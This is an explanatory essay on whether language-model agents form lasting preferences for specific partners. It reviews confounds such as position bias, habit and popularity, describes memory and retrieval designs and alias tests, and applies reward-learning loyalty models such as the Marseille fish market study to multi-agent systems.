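# Do AI Agents Develop Lasting Preferences for Particular Partners?

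## What counts as a lasting preference for a partner

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict and produce more text. A language-model agent is such a model run over many steps by software that lets it call tools, send messages and keep notes. Developers often give an agent a persona, a fixed description of character or background in its instructions. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that respond to one another's output. In some of these systems, one agent splits up a job and recruits others to do the parts. In others, the agents trade or play games, and a few social platforms exist for agents alone. Agents in such settings often have some choice about whom to deal with, and they may meet the same agents many times.

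A partner preference is a tendency to choose or favour one specific agent beyond what its traits, group, popularity or availability explain. An agent can show this preference in whom it messages, hires or asks for help, or in how it treats a partner, such as how much it shares and how soon it forgives a failure. An agent that can't choose its partners can therefore still have a preference. If a newcomer with the same description, group and standing replaced agent B, and agent A behaved exactly as before, A had no preference for B.

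A preference can persist across encounters, sessions or tasks, and these are different tests. Within one session, the earlier exchanges may still be in the text that the model reads at each step. A new session usually starts without that text, so A has to learn what distinguishes B from stored notes, instructions or a shared record. Persisting across tasks is harder still. For example, A would have to favour B as a negotiator after knowing B only as a translator. Long contact alone proves little, because fifty exchanges in a row with the only agent online involve no choice, and two agents that automatically answer each other's last message can go on indefinitely.

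The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing against another. People have long disputed whether that ranking is a state of mind or just a pattern of choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, but most economists did not follow him. For language models, the behavioural definition is the practical one. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, and they made 20 models carry out the tasks the models picked instead of only ranking them. They point out that this definition avoids the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Likewise, an agent's behaviour alone does not show feeling or attachment, however long it stays with B. A message calling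 B a dear friend does not show it either, since a model that learned from human writing can produce that sentence whether or not it feels anything.

### Five look-alikes

Agent A may pick agent B because B's profile describes an organised, detail-focused worker, in which case any other agent with the same description would do as well. In a log showing only who worked with whom, this preference for a trait could look like loyalty to B. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had a host agent choose one collaborator from six candidates with different personality descriptions. They reassigned the candidates' names and reshuffled the list on every trial, so loyalty to an individual could not arise. Hosts without a persona still chose very unevenly, taking the conscientious candidate in 103 of 150 trials, the open one in 33, the neurotic one in 14, and the other three in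 none.

Favouring a group produces a similar pattern. If A gives more to B because B is on the Blue team, A should give about as much to a Blue agent it doesn't know. Chen (2026) made this comparison in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, using strangers with group labels.

General popularity is harder to spot because it builds on itself. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied it with songs in place of partners. Agents running on 13 different models looked through 48 newly generated titles, picked four to read in full, and decided which, if any, to recommend. For each model, one population could not see other agents' recommendations, and sixteen others saw a running count of them. Seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from the independent pattern in every model, and parallel populations came to favour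 different songs. When the most recommended songs also appeared first in the list, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, again in all 13 models. Songs do not interact with the agents choosing them, so the size of the effect may differ for partners. But an agent that picks B from a list with visible ratings may be responding only to B's rating.

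List position can strongly affect which tool a model chooses when the options are otherwise similar. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools with identical listings, and the first-listed tool's share of selections was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. In more exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the other way, choosing the first-listed tool only 21% of the time. *BiasBusters* (2025), which compared choices among interchangeable online services, found that some models strongly preferred particular providers and were little affected by order, others showed the reverse, and a few showed both biases.

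Habit belongs with position because a slight bias from the order of a list can turn into repeated choice. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had three models choose 100 times between two planets, each of which gave a reward with a probability of one in four. People split such choices about evenly. Under the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90 to 97% of runs. They nearly always began with the planet called X, and an early reward tended to keep them there. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tests a related tendency by repeating one action up to 100 times in the history that a model reads. The model may then keep choosing that action even when it brings poor rewards. If the options were partners, the same habit would look like loyalty to one of them.

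### Why expected payoff is the hardest to separate

The last thing that can be mistaken for a lasting preference is a forecast, where A chooses B because it expects B to do the job better. Such a forecast can rest on B's own record, so it depends on who B is, unlike a group label or a place in a list. It is also harder to control for. An experimenter can shuffle a list completely, but can only tell an agent that the candidates are equally good, and the agent may still infer differences from whatever else it reads.

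That seems to have happened in the personality experiment. The prompt stated that all six candidates had the same underlying model, capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. Hosts still chose the open candidate in every creative trial, saying the work called for "novel, unconventional approaches". Wang, Chiu and colleagues conclude that hosts read personality as a sign of ability despite the instruction. The difficulty grows when partners have a shared past, because familiarity can itself raise the payoff. After twenty jobs together, A may need to explain less to B, and B's mistakes may be easier to anticipate.

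*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates such a decision into a belief about the current situation, a preference over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. A might choose B because it believes B is reliable or because it places a higher value on dealing with B. An experimenter has to control for what A believes to distinguish these explanations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to attempt this. In each of its games, the model learns the partner's exact rule in advance, for instance that the partner will copy the model's previous move, and then faces 500 scenarios with varying stakes and returns. If A believed the disclosure and still favoured one of two partners that followed the same rule, different expectations of how they would behave would be a much weaker explanation.

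There is a good case for calling a choice a preference even when it rests wholly on expected payoff. People value most goods for what they can do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her choice depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. If she wants warmth, she prefers the wood, even though it is a means to something else. Similarly, someone who always calls the same plumber because the repairs hold has a preference for that plumber in the ordinary sense, and the other plumbers miss out on the work whatever the motive.

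The opposing view is that A ranks only outcomes, and chooses B because it currently expects B to produce the best one. If C's record became slightly better than B's, A would switch, so there is no attachment to B to explain. On this view, saying "A prefers B" adds nothing to "A expects B to deliver", and it wrongly suggests that A will stay when B starts to fail.

The disagreement is about what A does when it expects B to perform only as well as another partner, C, or worse. Suppose B completes 80% of its jobs and C completes 85%, and A has good evidence of both figures. An agent guided only by expected performance moves to C. An agent that stays with B gives up five successful jobs in every hundred, and that loss measures the strength of its preference. The preference has to be measured over time, because an agent that updates slowly will also stay with B for a while after the figures change.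 It seems reasonable to call a preference driven by payoff an instrumental partner preference, and to make any stronger claim only about an agent that keeps choosing B after ample opportunity to learn that C does better.

### A worked example: 40 requests out of 100

Suppose that agent A has 100 requests to hand out and that four partners, B, C, D and E, are available throughout. A sends 40 to B and 20 to each of the others. Even choice predicts 25 for B. If A drew a partner at random each time, B would receive 40 or more in only about 7 out of every 10,000 such series, so luck is a poor explanation. (The calculation treats each request as a fresh draw. An agent that reads its own log and repeats itself could reach 40 from a single early accident.)

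But an even split may be the wrong comparison. If every other agent also sends B 40% of its requests, the expected figure for A is 40, so the excess is zero and A shows no preference of its own. The agents may all favour B because it is good at the work, well known or always at the top of the list. If the other agents send B only 25%, A's excess is 15 requests and needs an explanation. Availability also changes the baseline. If D and E had been offline for half of the requests, an even split among the agents present would have given B 37 or 38.

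The comparison with other agents is conservative because it detects only preferences particular to A. If every agent came to favour B through its own good dealings with B, the excess would be zero and the comparison would miss those preferences.

Now assume the other agents divide their requests evenly, so the 15 extra requests are specific to A. B is always first in the list, each entry includes a short personality description, and A keeps notes on past dealings under its partners' names. Any of these could explain the 40 requests to B. Three simple changes give different results depending on the cause. The figures show how many of 100 requests the agent originally called B should then receive.

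| What produces the 40 | After shuffling the list | After B and C swap names | After withholding A's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place in the list | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| The name itself | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| The description beside the name | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A's record of past dealings | 40 | 20 | 25 |

Shuffling the order puts B first only a quarter of the time, so if A gives 40% of its requests to whoever is first and 20% to each of the others, B's share averages 25%. Swapping B's and C's names, the simplest form of an alias test, moves the extra requests to C if A has been following the name or the notes filed under it. Withholding the history shows which of the two A was following. None of these three changes affects a preference for B's description, so an experimenter would have to swap the descriptions to detect it.

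Only the last row could be a partner preference, but habit can produce the same numbers. An agent that repeats the most common name in its log would also give 40, 20 and 25. One way to distinguish the two is to add to the log a long run of requests to C that all turned out badly. An agent acting from habit would drift towards C, while one judging partners by their record should not.

Many alias tests use new names instead of swapping existing ones. B appears as an unknown agent while A's notes still refer to "B", so A can't connect the two by name. If the favouritism disappears, it depended on recognising B. Otherwise, it depended on something still in view, such as a description or a team label. The test is most reliable when A chooses from a list, because in live conversation B's writing style may reveal who it is.

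### Repeated worlds and chance baselines

When agents can talk to anyone, researchers often have no list to shuffle. Almost any run will produce some pairs in steady contact, and it is easy to explain afterwards why they suited each other. Researchers can instead run the same world several times with the same personas, empty memories and schedule. The runs diverge because the model samples its words with some randomness, which also changes the timing of events. If A and B pair up in most runs, something about them or their starting conditions brings them together. If A has a different steady partner each time, the pairing was largely due to chance and then reinforced by later interactions.

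A partnership can persist within one run without recurring in others. One that began by accident may last as long as any other in its run, and memory of shared dealings may well sustain it. Repeating the world shows whether the pairing was predictable from the start. Similarly, in one setting of the bandit experiment, DeepSeek's choices averaged an even split between the two planets over 200 runs, although within a single run it tended to stick to one planet.

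Some pairs will recur by chance, and how many depends on the share of pairs that become steady in each run. Suppose 20 agents can form 190 pairs, and 19 of those pairs (10%) become steady in each of five runs. If every pair is equally likely to become steady, the expected number that do so in at least three runs is about 1.6 (190 times the probability of three or more successes in five tries at 10% each).

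Agents are seldom equally sociable, though. If four of the 20 are very talkative, each of the six pairs among them might have a 60% chance of becoming steady, and every other pair a chance of about 8%, which keeps the total at 19 per run. The expected number of recurring pairs then rises to about five, even though no agent prefers any partner. A researcher who observed five and compared them with 1.6 would report a threefold excess caused entirely by differences in talkativeness.

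A better baseline accounts for sociability by keeping each agent's number of steady partners fixed while randomizing who they are. Within each run, a program takes two steady pairs, say A with B and C with D, and swaps their partners to give A with D and C with B. After many swaps, it counts how many pairs recur across the reshuffled runs. It repeats the whole procedure several hundred times to find the range expected by chance. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) used this method for a world of fifty agents in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*.

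Pairs that recur more often than in this baseline may still do so because the agents share a group or have well-matched personas, both of which exist from the start of every run. Swapping partners only within the same group, or only among agents with similar descriptions, would control for this. But it also allows fewer swaps, which makes a real preference harder to detect.

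## What an agent carries from one encounter to the next

A language model by itself retains nothing from a conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that anything newer than the model's training has to arrive through the input. So if agent A favours agent B because of something B did earlier, a record of that action must have reached A, and that record can be in any of five places.

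| Where the preference is stored | Who writes it | How long it lasts | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, through training | Until the developer changes the model | Retraining, or moving A to another model |
| Current context | A, its partners and the software that runs A | Usually one session | The end of the session, or a length limit that pushes out older text |
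| Self-written memory | A | Across sessions | Deletion, or a later summary that leaves B out |
| Relationship record | Software, in a format the designer chose | Across sessions | A reset, or a change in B's identifier |
| Platform score | B's clients, or the platform | As long as B keeps its account | B opening a new account |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and every copy of a model shares them. They are unlikely to hold a preference for one particular agent unless training involved that agent. They could hold a bias towards a kind of agent, since *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* found that models reliably recognise peers from their own model family and from prominent families such as GPT and Claude. Memory in the weights is also harder to inspect and edit than text, as the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out, so nobody can remove information about a particular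 agent by deleting a line.

Self-written notes are easier to read, but their form affects which later decisions they can support. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that log everything an agent observes, periodically condense the log into broader reflections, or extract single facts. After the same episode, A might store "B sent the corrected file at 14:05", "B is dependable" or "B knows date formats". Only the note that B is dependable gives A much reason to choose B for an unrelated job.

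The designer of a relationship record decides whether an agent can form a preference for a particular partner. In the coordination game of *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents remember their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each entry records the agent's choice, its partner's choice and whether they matched, but not who the partner was. An agent with this memory can't favour a particular partner, however many entries it has. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests the opposite design, in which an entry can belong to everyone, one user, one agent or a single user-agent pair. Without the pair category, details of a user's work reached that user's personal tasks with other agents in 95% of cases, compared with 22% with it.

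### From one favour to the next request

Suppose agent A keeps failing to export customer records. It asks agent B, which finds that the dates are in the wrong format. The exchange stays in A's context for the rest of the session, so A can return to B without a memory system. Before the session ends and the context is lost, A writes a note: "B found the date error in the export within minutes. Ask B first about data problems."

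The next day the software starts A again with its instructions, a new task (a failed import) and a list of available agents. *Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a common way of retrieving the note. A writes a query, such as "Who can help with a failed data import?" The software converts the query and every stored note into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and copies the closest few notes, for example two, into A's prompt. The note about B scores 0.82 for similarity, a note on restarting imports 0.74, and a note that C once repaired an import 0.71, so A reads about B but not about C. It picks B, the import works, and A writes a second favourable note about B.

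The note about C missed selection by three hundredths of a point in a search that A did not see. As notes about B accumulate, the note about C becomes less likely to be included in A's prompt, and A may end up working almost entirely with B without ever comparing B with C.

Retrieval can also hide a preference. If A later needs a translator, a query about French contracts may not retrieve the note about date errors, and A will treat B as a stranger. An experimenter would conclude that the preference does not persist across tasks, although A might well have chosen B if it had seen the note. Because the preference is stored as text, copying the note to another agent could give that agent the same preference even if it has never dealt with B.

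### When a name stops identifying an agent

A's note is useful only while the name "B" still refers to the agent that did the work. If an operator starts ten copies of B with the same weights and instructions, A's experience with one is fair evidence about the other nine. The one A worked with differs only in what it has stored since, such as its own notes on working with A. To find out whether A prefers B or just B's model, an experimenter could offer A a choice between B and a fresh copy.

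*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) examines whether an agent survives the replacement of its model, and whether two processes that start from the same memory are both the original. It proposes that the lasting agent consists of its identity, memory and executable code, and that the model is a replaceable part. This definition may suit a user who wants the same assistant after an upgrade, but it suits A less well. If B's operator switches to a cheaper model, B keeps its name, notes and rating but may lose the skill that A wrote down.

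B can also behave badly and come back under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how this affects cooperation among people on the internet. In each period, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see the full history attached to every name.

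If names are permanent, full cooperation is stable. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone in good standing, and they defect for one period against anyone who broke this rule in the period before. A player who cheats gains 1 point in that period (2 instead of 1). To get back into good standing, it must cooperate while its next partner defects, so it loses 2 points (−1 instead of 1). The cheat remains in the game to take this loss with probability 1 − α, where α is the share of players who leave each period. A player therefore gains nothing overall by cheating as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which means no more than half of the players leave each period.

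When new names are free, a player who cheats can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. Players could threaten to defect forever after anyone defects once, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation permanently. Alternatively, newcomers can "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players for a while. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better than this in a large population whose members have limited lifetimes and sometimes make mistakes. However, honest newcomers are treated poorly too. Entry fees would avoid this but keep out people with little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person one irreplaceable pseudonym per community without revealing who they are.

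Many AI agents are in the same position as those internet users. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets clients attach public feedback to an agent's identity but does not tie that identity to a verified owner. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli point out in *Tempting the Agent* (2026) that a good reputation also increases what an agent can steal. Suppose an agent can steal half of the money it handles, earns a 5% fee if it stays honest, and needs $100 to re-establish itself under a new name. When it handles $100, it loses $50 by stealing and earns $5 by staying honest. When it handles $1,000, it gains $400 by stealing and $50 by staying honest. Future fees or a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct may still make honesty the better choice.

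In a log, an agent that distrusts all newcomers can also look as if it prefers particular partners, because it keeps going back to the ones it knows. A researcher could distinguish distrust of newcomers from partner preference by offering the agent a stranger with an equally long public record.

### Do agents adapt to the partner they have?

An agent might also treat B differently without choosing B, for instance by developing a shorthand that only the two of them use. People do this readily. Two players who repeatedly describe the same odd shape to each other start with something like "the one that looks like an amber-orange dinosaur" and soon just say "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this agreement on how to describe something a conceptual pact.

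Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, gave a shape-description task to 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and compared them with 42 human pairs from an earlier study. One player describes a highlighted shape in a set of 20, and the other has to find it. After a correct guess they swap roles. The agents had access to all earlier images and messages. As a control, the researchers built artificial pairs by taking rounds from two different real pairs and matching them by shape and approximate stage of the task. Both players in an artificial pair had experience with the shape, but not with each other.

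The researchers then measured the share of turns containing wording that both members of a pair used. For agents, this share averaged 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in recombined ones, with no statistically detectable difference. Among people, about one turn in five contained shared wording in real pairs, and the odds were almost seven times higher than in recombined pairs. Late in the session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while agents still used about 90%.

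The overlap figures are weaker evidence than they look because the agents' messages were so long. Agents produced about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, against about 7 for people, and a message that long will share some wording with almost any other description of the same shape. Scores were near 0.98 in both conditions, which left hardly any room for a partner effect to show. The fact that agents didn't shorten their descriptions is stronger evidence, although they had less opportunity to do so. Their sessions ended at the first rule violation, so a pair described each shape only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people.

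The instructions also offered no reward for brevity, which seems to matter. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) found that models can settle on efficient expressions when explicitly told to, but fail to infer the need for efficiency on their own. The models' failure to form pacts therefore looks more like default behavior than a fixed limit on what they can do.

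In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues studied adaptation in decisions about risk. Players choose one of nine locations. Location 1 earns 1 point, location 2 earns 4, and so on up to 81, but the chance of a predator attack, which loses the player 10 points, also rises from location 1 to location 9. Players have to learn these chances over 120 rounds alone. They then play 60 rounds with one partner. In these rounds, each player predicts the partner's choice and makes its own, then both are placed at the midpoint and share the result. The researchers ran 800 agents on Llama-3.3-70B with cautious, neutral or bold personas, and compared them with 764 people.

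A weight *w*, fitted to each player's choices, measures accommodation. In the model, a location's value is *w* times its closeness to where the player expects the partner to go, plus (1 − *w*) times the player's own preference for it. A player with a weight of 0 ignores the partner, one with a weight of 1 follows the partner completely, and one with a negative weight favors locations farther from where it expects the partner to go. The average weight was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people, and 42% of agents had a weight of zero or below, against 22% of people. Among agents, the average ranged from 0.00 in bold-neutral pairs to 0.39 in cautious-neutral pairs.

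People and agents differed more in how they adjusted from round to round. When a person's choice went beyond their partner's, the person moved back in the next round by about 0.37 steps for each step of difference, while agents moved back by 0.08. People also responded to a partner's move towards them with a move of their own, but agents showed no detectable response. Forgetting can't explain the agents' weaker responses, because every prompt contained the complete table of earlier rounds.

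The study covers one model, and its personas may have made the agents unusually rigid. Each agent also had only one partner, so the weight shows how much the agent accommodated that partner, but not whether it would have accommodated a different one less.

### How memory design changes behaviour towards partners

If agents make little use of a full history, a different kind of record might lead them to treat partners more differently. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), a hundred agents with assigned personalities, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, moved around a plane and played a cooperate-or-defect game with whoever was nearby. The software kept a separate history for each opponent and added the latest encounters with each neighbour to the agent's prompt. Agents cooperated 90% of the time with no history, 26% with one remembered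 encounter per opponent, and 8% with three. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5. Agents could have used the records to stay close to reliable partners, but most withdrew from everybody. Agents without assigned personalities largely kept cooperating, so the records alone did not cause the drop in cooperation.

How an agent treats a partner can depend more on what its records contain than on how many there are. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents play the same partners for up to 500 rounds, using seven open models and four games. Showing agents more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In a game about trusting a partner with money, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when it saw the last 2 rounds and under 10% when it saw the last 80. When the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78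 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way.

Giving one partner's record to another tests whether the link between record and partner matters. Neither experiment did this, but Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) did in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, using teams of six agents answering questions. Each agent received one passage of text, and the same two agents always got the passages with the evidence. Before revising its answer, an agent read one teammate's answer. A formula chose the teammate using a separate record for each pair of agents, favouring peers whose answers had led to good revisions and peers the agent had seldom consulted. After 40 questions, the researchers started a second set with the records intact, empty or shuffled among the peers.

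Agents with intact records consulted other agents with evidence more often than agents with empty records did, by 4.9 percentage points on Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points on Gemma-4-31B. On Qwen, agents also chose more rewarding peers with intact records than with shuffled ones, so it mattered that each record matched its peer. On Gemma, that comparison was inconclusive. Answers did not become detectably more accurate with either model.

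In another condition, the language model chose which peer to read after seeing how often it had consulted each one and the average reward it had received. Gemma agents picked the same peer almost every time. Qwen agents also concentrated their choices heavily, but chose about as poorly as random selection would. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) found something similar in psychological tasks without partners, where memory made agents repeat earlier decisions more than people do.

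Chu and colleagues also tested what happens when a good record goes out of date. Using the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, they moved the evidence to two agents that had not held it before. Agents with intact records then scored 1.5 points lower than agents starting afresh, on a 100-point scale of answer accuracy. The main comparison, between this loss and the result when the evidence did not move, was too imprecise to establish that the outdated records caused the loss.

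## How learning from reward can produce loyalty

In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, a formula sent agents back to the teammates whose answers had helped them before. Economists studied similar rules in the 1990s to explain buyers' loyalty at the wholesale fish market in Marseille. Buyers there could go to any of 45 sellers, none of whom posted prices, yet many bought nearly all their fish from one. In *Market Organisation and Trading Relationships*, Weisbuch, Kirman and Herreiner (1997) showed that buyers who learn only from their own past profits can become loyal even if the sellers are identical.

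### Attachment in the Marseille fish market

In the model, a buyer visits one seller a day and keeps a number *J* for each seller that measures the buyer's attachment to that seller. Every day each *J* shrinks by a fraction *g*, and the *J* of the seller who made the sale grows by the buyer's profit, *p*. The chance of visiting a seller is proportional to exp(*bJ*), where *b* sets how strongly the buyer responds to differences in attachment. At *b* = 0 the buyer picks at random, and at a very high *b* it always goes to the seller with the highest *J*.

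Suppose two sellers never run out of fish and give the same profit. Let *P* be the chance that the buyer visits seller 1. On an average day, *J*₁ changes by *pP* − *gJ*₁ and *J*₂ by *p*(1 − *P*) − *gJ*₂, so seller 1's lead, *D* = *J*₁ − *J*₂, changes by *p*(2*P* − 1) − *gD*. Under the exponential rule, 2*P* − 1 is roughly *bD*/2 when the lead is small, so the lead changes by about (*pb*/2 − *g*)*D* a day. If *pb*/2 is less than *g*, the lead shrinks because the buyer forgets it faster than extra visits build it up. Any accidental lead grows, and loyalty appears, when *b* exceeds 2*g*/*p*, which is also the threshold that Weisbuch and colleagues derive.

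With *g* = 0.1 and *p* = 1, the threshold is 0.2. The lead stops growing once *gD* equals *p*(2*P* − 1), and at that point the two attachments add up to *p*/*g*, or 10. Solving for *P* gives these values:

| *b* | Share of visits to the favourite | Attachment to the favourite | Attachment to the other seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 50% (no favourite) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.21 | 69% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 8.6 | 1.4 |
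| 0.30 | 93% | 9.3 | 0.7 |

A small change in *b* around 0.2 turns an indifferent buyer into one with a clear favourite. Which seller becomes the favourite depends on luck in the early visits.

The derivation replaces each day's random visit with its average, so Weisbuch and colleagues checked it by simulating 30 buyers and three sellers. Having three sellers raises the threshold to 3*g*/*p*, or 0.3. By day 50, every buyer had become loyal to one seller when *b* was twice the threshold, and none had when *b* was 15% of it. When forgetting was faster or profits were larger, each visit changed the attachments more, and a few visits to other sellers could permanently change a buyer's favourite.

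Loyalty also raised profits in the simulation. Each seller stocked the amount it had sold the day before, so when buyers chose sellers at random, some sellers ran out of fish while others threw fish away. Under those conditions, buyers earned 88% of the possible profit and sellers 74%. Once everyone had a regular partner, demand became predictable and both groups earned almost all of it.

The buyers in this model have partner preferences as defined earlier. Neither the sellers' traits nor their general popularity can explain these preferences, because the sellers are identical and different buyers settle on different ones. In models where buyers imitate each other, they all end up at the same shop instead.

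A buyer can stay loyal even after its usual seller becomes the worse choice. Suppose the usual seller raises its price, so that a visit there now yields 0.9 while a visit to the other seller still yields 1. With *g* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, the equations still have a stable solution in which the buyer makes 89% of its visits to the usual seller. This buyer stores only a running total for each seller, yet it passes the stricter test of choosing B after ample opportunity to learn that C does better, because it visits the better seller about one day in nine and still doesn't switch. The stable solution disappears only when the usual seller's yield falls below about 0.82. Once the buyer has left, the usual seller can't win it back just by matching the competitor's price.

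The buyer stays because *J* adds up profits instead of averaging them. A seller that gets eight times as many visits as another ends up with a much higher score, even if each visit is slightly less profitable. A buyer that recorded its average profit per visit would give two identical sellers the same score and, in the long run, divide its visits evenly. Whether learning from reward produces loyalty therefore depends on whether the buyer adds or averages its profits, which someone observing only its choices can't see.

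The Marseille records fit the model fairly well. They cover 237,162 sales between January 1988 and June 1991. Of 178 regular cod buyers in 1989, 86 made more than 95% of their monthly purchases from a single seller. The largest cod seller had 43% of the market, so popularity alone would not concentrate purchases that much. The model also predicts more loyalty among buyers with more to gain, since the threshold falls as *p* rises. Buyers who bought more than two tons of cod over 36 months made 85% of their purchases from their favourite seller, compared with 56% for smaller buyers.

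Weisbuch and colleagues considered whether buyers were just choosing the kind of seller that suited them. They found two clusters of cod sellers, five with low prices and large quantities and thirty with high prices and small quantities, and buyers were loyal to particular sellers within both. That weakens the explanation but doesn't exclude finer differences, such as fish quality or service. Sellers may also reward regulars. In *Evolving Market Structure* (Kirman and Vriend, 2001), a later model of the Marseille market, sellers decide both what price to ask and how to treat loyal customers. *What's that got to do with the price of fish?* (Gallegati, Giulioni and colleagues, 2010) reports that loyalty was weaker at the fish market in Ancona than in Marseille, but still significant. Ancona runs three auctions at once, in which the price falls until someone buys. Nobody could swap the sellers'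 names in either market, so we can't tell from the records how much of the loyalty came from learning.

### Early luck and forgetting

An agent can also develop a favourite without responding strongly to small differences. In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (Skyrms and Pemantle, 2000), each of ten agents visits one of the others every morning, choosing each host with a probability proportional to the weight it gives that host. All weights start at 1, and every visit is equally pleasant and adds 1 to the visitor's weight for the host. An agent's first visit raises that host's chance of being chosen next from 1 in 9 (11%) to 2 in 10 (20%), and a second visit to the same host raises it to 3 in 11 (27%).

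A host's expected chance of being visited tomorrow always equals its chance today. The rule therefore preserves early luck, whereas the fish-market rule amplifies luck above its threshold. Luck persists because the total weight keeps growing, so each visit matters less than the one before. After 1,000 visits, one more changes a host's chance by less than a thousandth. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that the chances settle down, but that they can settle at any division among the hosts. In one simulation, an agent ended up visiting another more than half the time, and the other agent did not favour it in return. A second run from the same start would produce different favourites.

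With forgetting, each agent instead ends up visiting a single host forever, even if all the hosts are equally good. Suppose each agent multiplies all its weights by 0.9 before adding the latest visit. The total weight then stays near 10, so the latest visit always makes up a tenth of it, and the weights of unvisited hosts shrink towards zero. If an agent's favourite has 90% of the weight, the chance that it gets every visit from then on is 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.919 and so on, or about 36%. If the agent does visit another host, it will sooner or later start another long run with one host, and eventually one of these runs never ends.

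When a visit also raises the host's weight for the visitor, forgetting usually splits the group into pairs whose members visit only each other. Occasionally several agents all visit one popular agent, which divides its time among them, but even a very small rate of random visits breaks up the larger clusters. If every visit is unpleasant and lowers the chance of another, agents keep going elsewhere, so visits spread out evenly and no favourites form.

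Forgetting creates loyalty here, while faster forgetting prevents it in the fish market, because the two rules turn records into choices differently. Buyers in the fish market respond to the absolute gap between two attachments, and forgetting shrinks that gap. A neglected seller's *J* can fall to zero, but exp(0) is 1, so the seller keeps some chance of a visit. Skyrms and Pemantle's agents respond only to the ratio between weights. Shrinking all the weights by the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged, and a host whose weight has fallen to almost nothing gets almost no visits.

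Loyalty can take longer to form than an experiment lasts. *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, by Pemantle and Skyrms, models six agents who form groups of three, with every meeting strengthening the ties among all three members. The paper proves that any amount of forgetting eventually splits a population into closed cliques of three, four or five. But simulations of up to a million rounds did not always reach that split. When agents forgot 50% per round, all 1,000 trials split into two cliques. At 40% forgetting, 994 did, at 30% only 13, and at 20% none. The waiting time grows exponentially as forgetting becomes milder, so an experimenter could watch a million rounds without seeing a split that is certain to happen eventually.

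A language-model agent doesn't calculate weights like these, but its notes can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of the failed data export, each success with B added another note that made A more likely to find B in its next search. The main difference is that a language model can read a bad review and act on it immediately, whereas Skyrms and Pemantle's agents need many visits to change which partner they favor.

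### When staying is the better bet

An agent might instead calculate whether staying with its partner would bring more reward than switching. Suppose A's current partner cooperates with probability *q* and a stranger with probability *r*. A gains *B* more when its partner cooperates than when it doesn't, and finding a new partner reduces A's reward by *c*. A's expected gain is then *qB* if it stays and *rB* − *c* if it switches, so it should stay when the difference, (*q* − *r*)*B* + *c*, is positive.

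Having to brief a new partner can justify staying with a worse one, but not for long. In the earlier comparison, B completed 80% of its jobs and C completed 85%. Suppose a completed job is worth 1 and briefing C means a one-time loss of 0.1. For one job, staying with B loses 0.05 on average but avoids the 0.1 loss, so A should stay. Over three jobs, staying loses 0.15 and still avoids only 0.1, so A should switch. If A is still with B after a hundred jobs, a briefing loss of that size can't be the reason.

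The rule treats *r* as known. In practice, A learns about strangers only by trying them, and an agent that stops after two bad experiences may never correct an inaccurate estimate. Its behaviour then looks like loyalty but results from that error. The rule also leaves out the value of trying a stranger, because A can keep a good one and leave a bad one.

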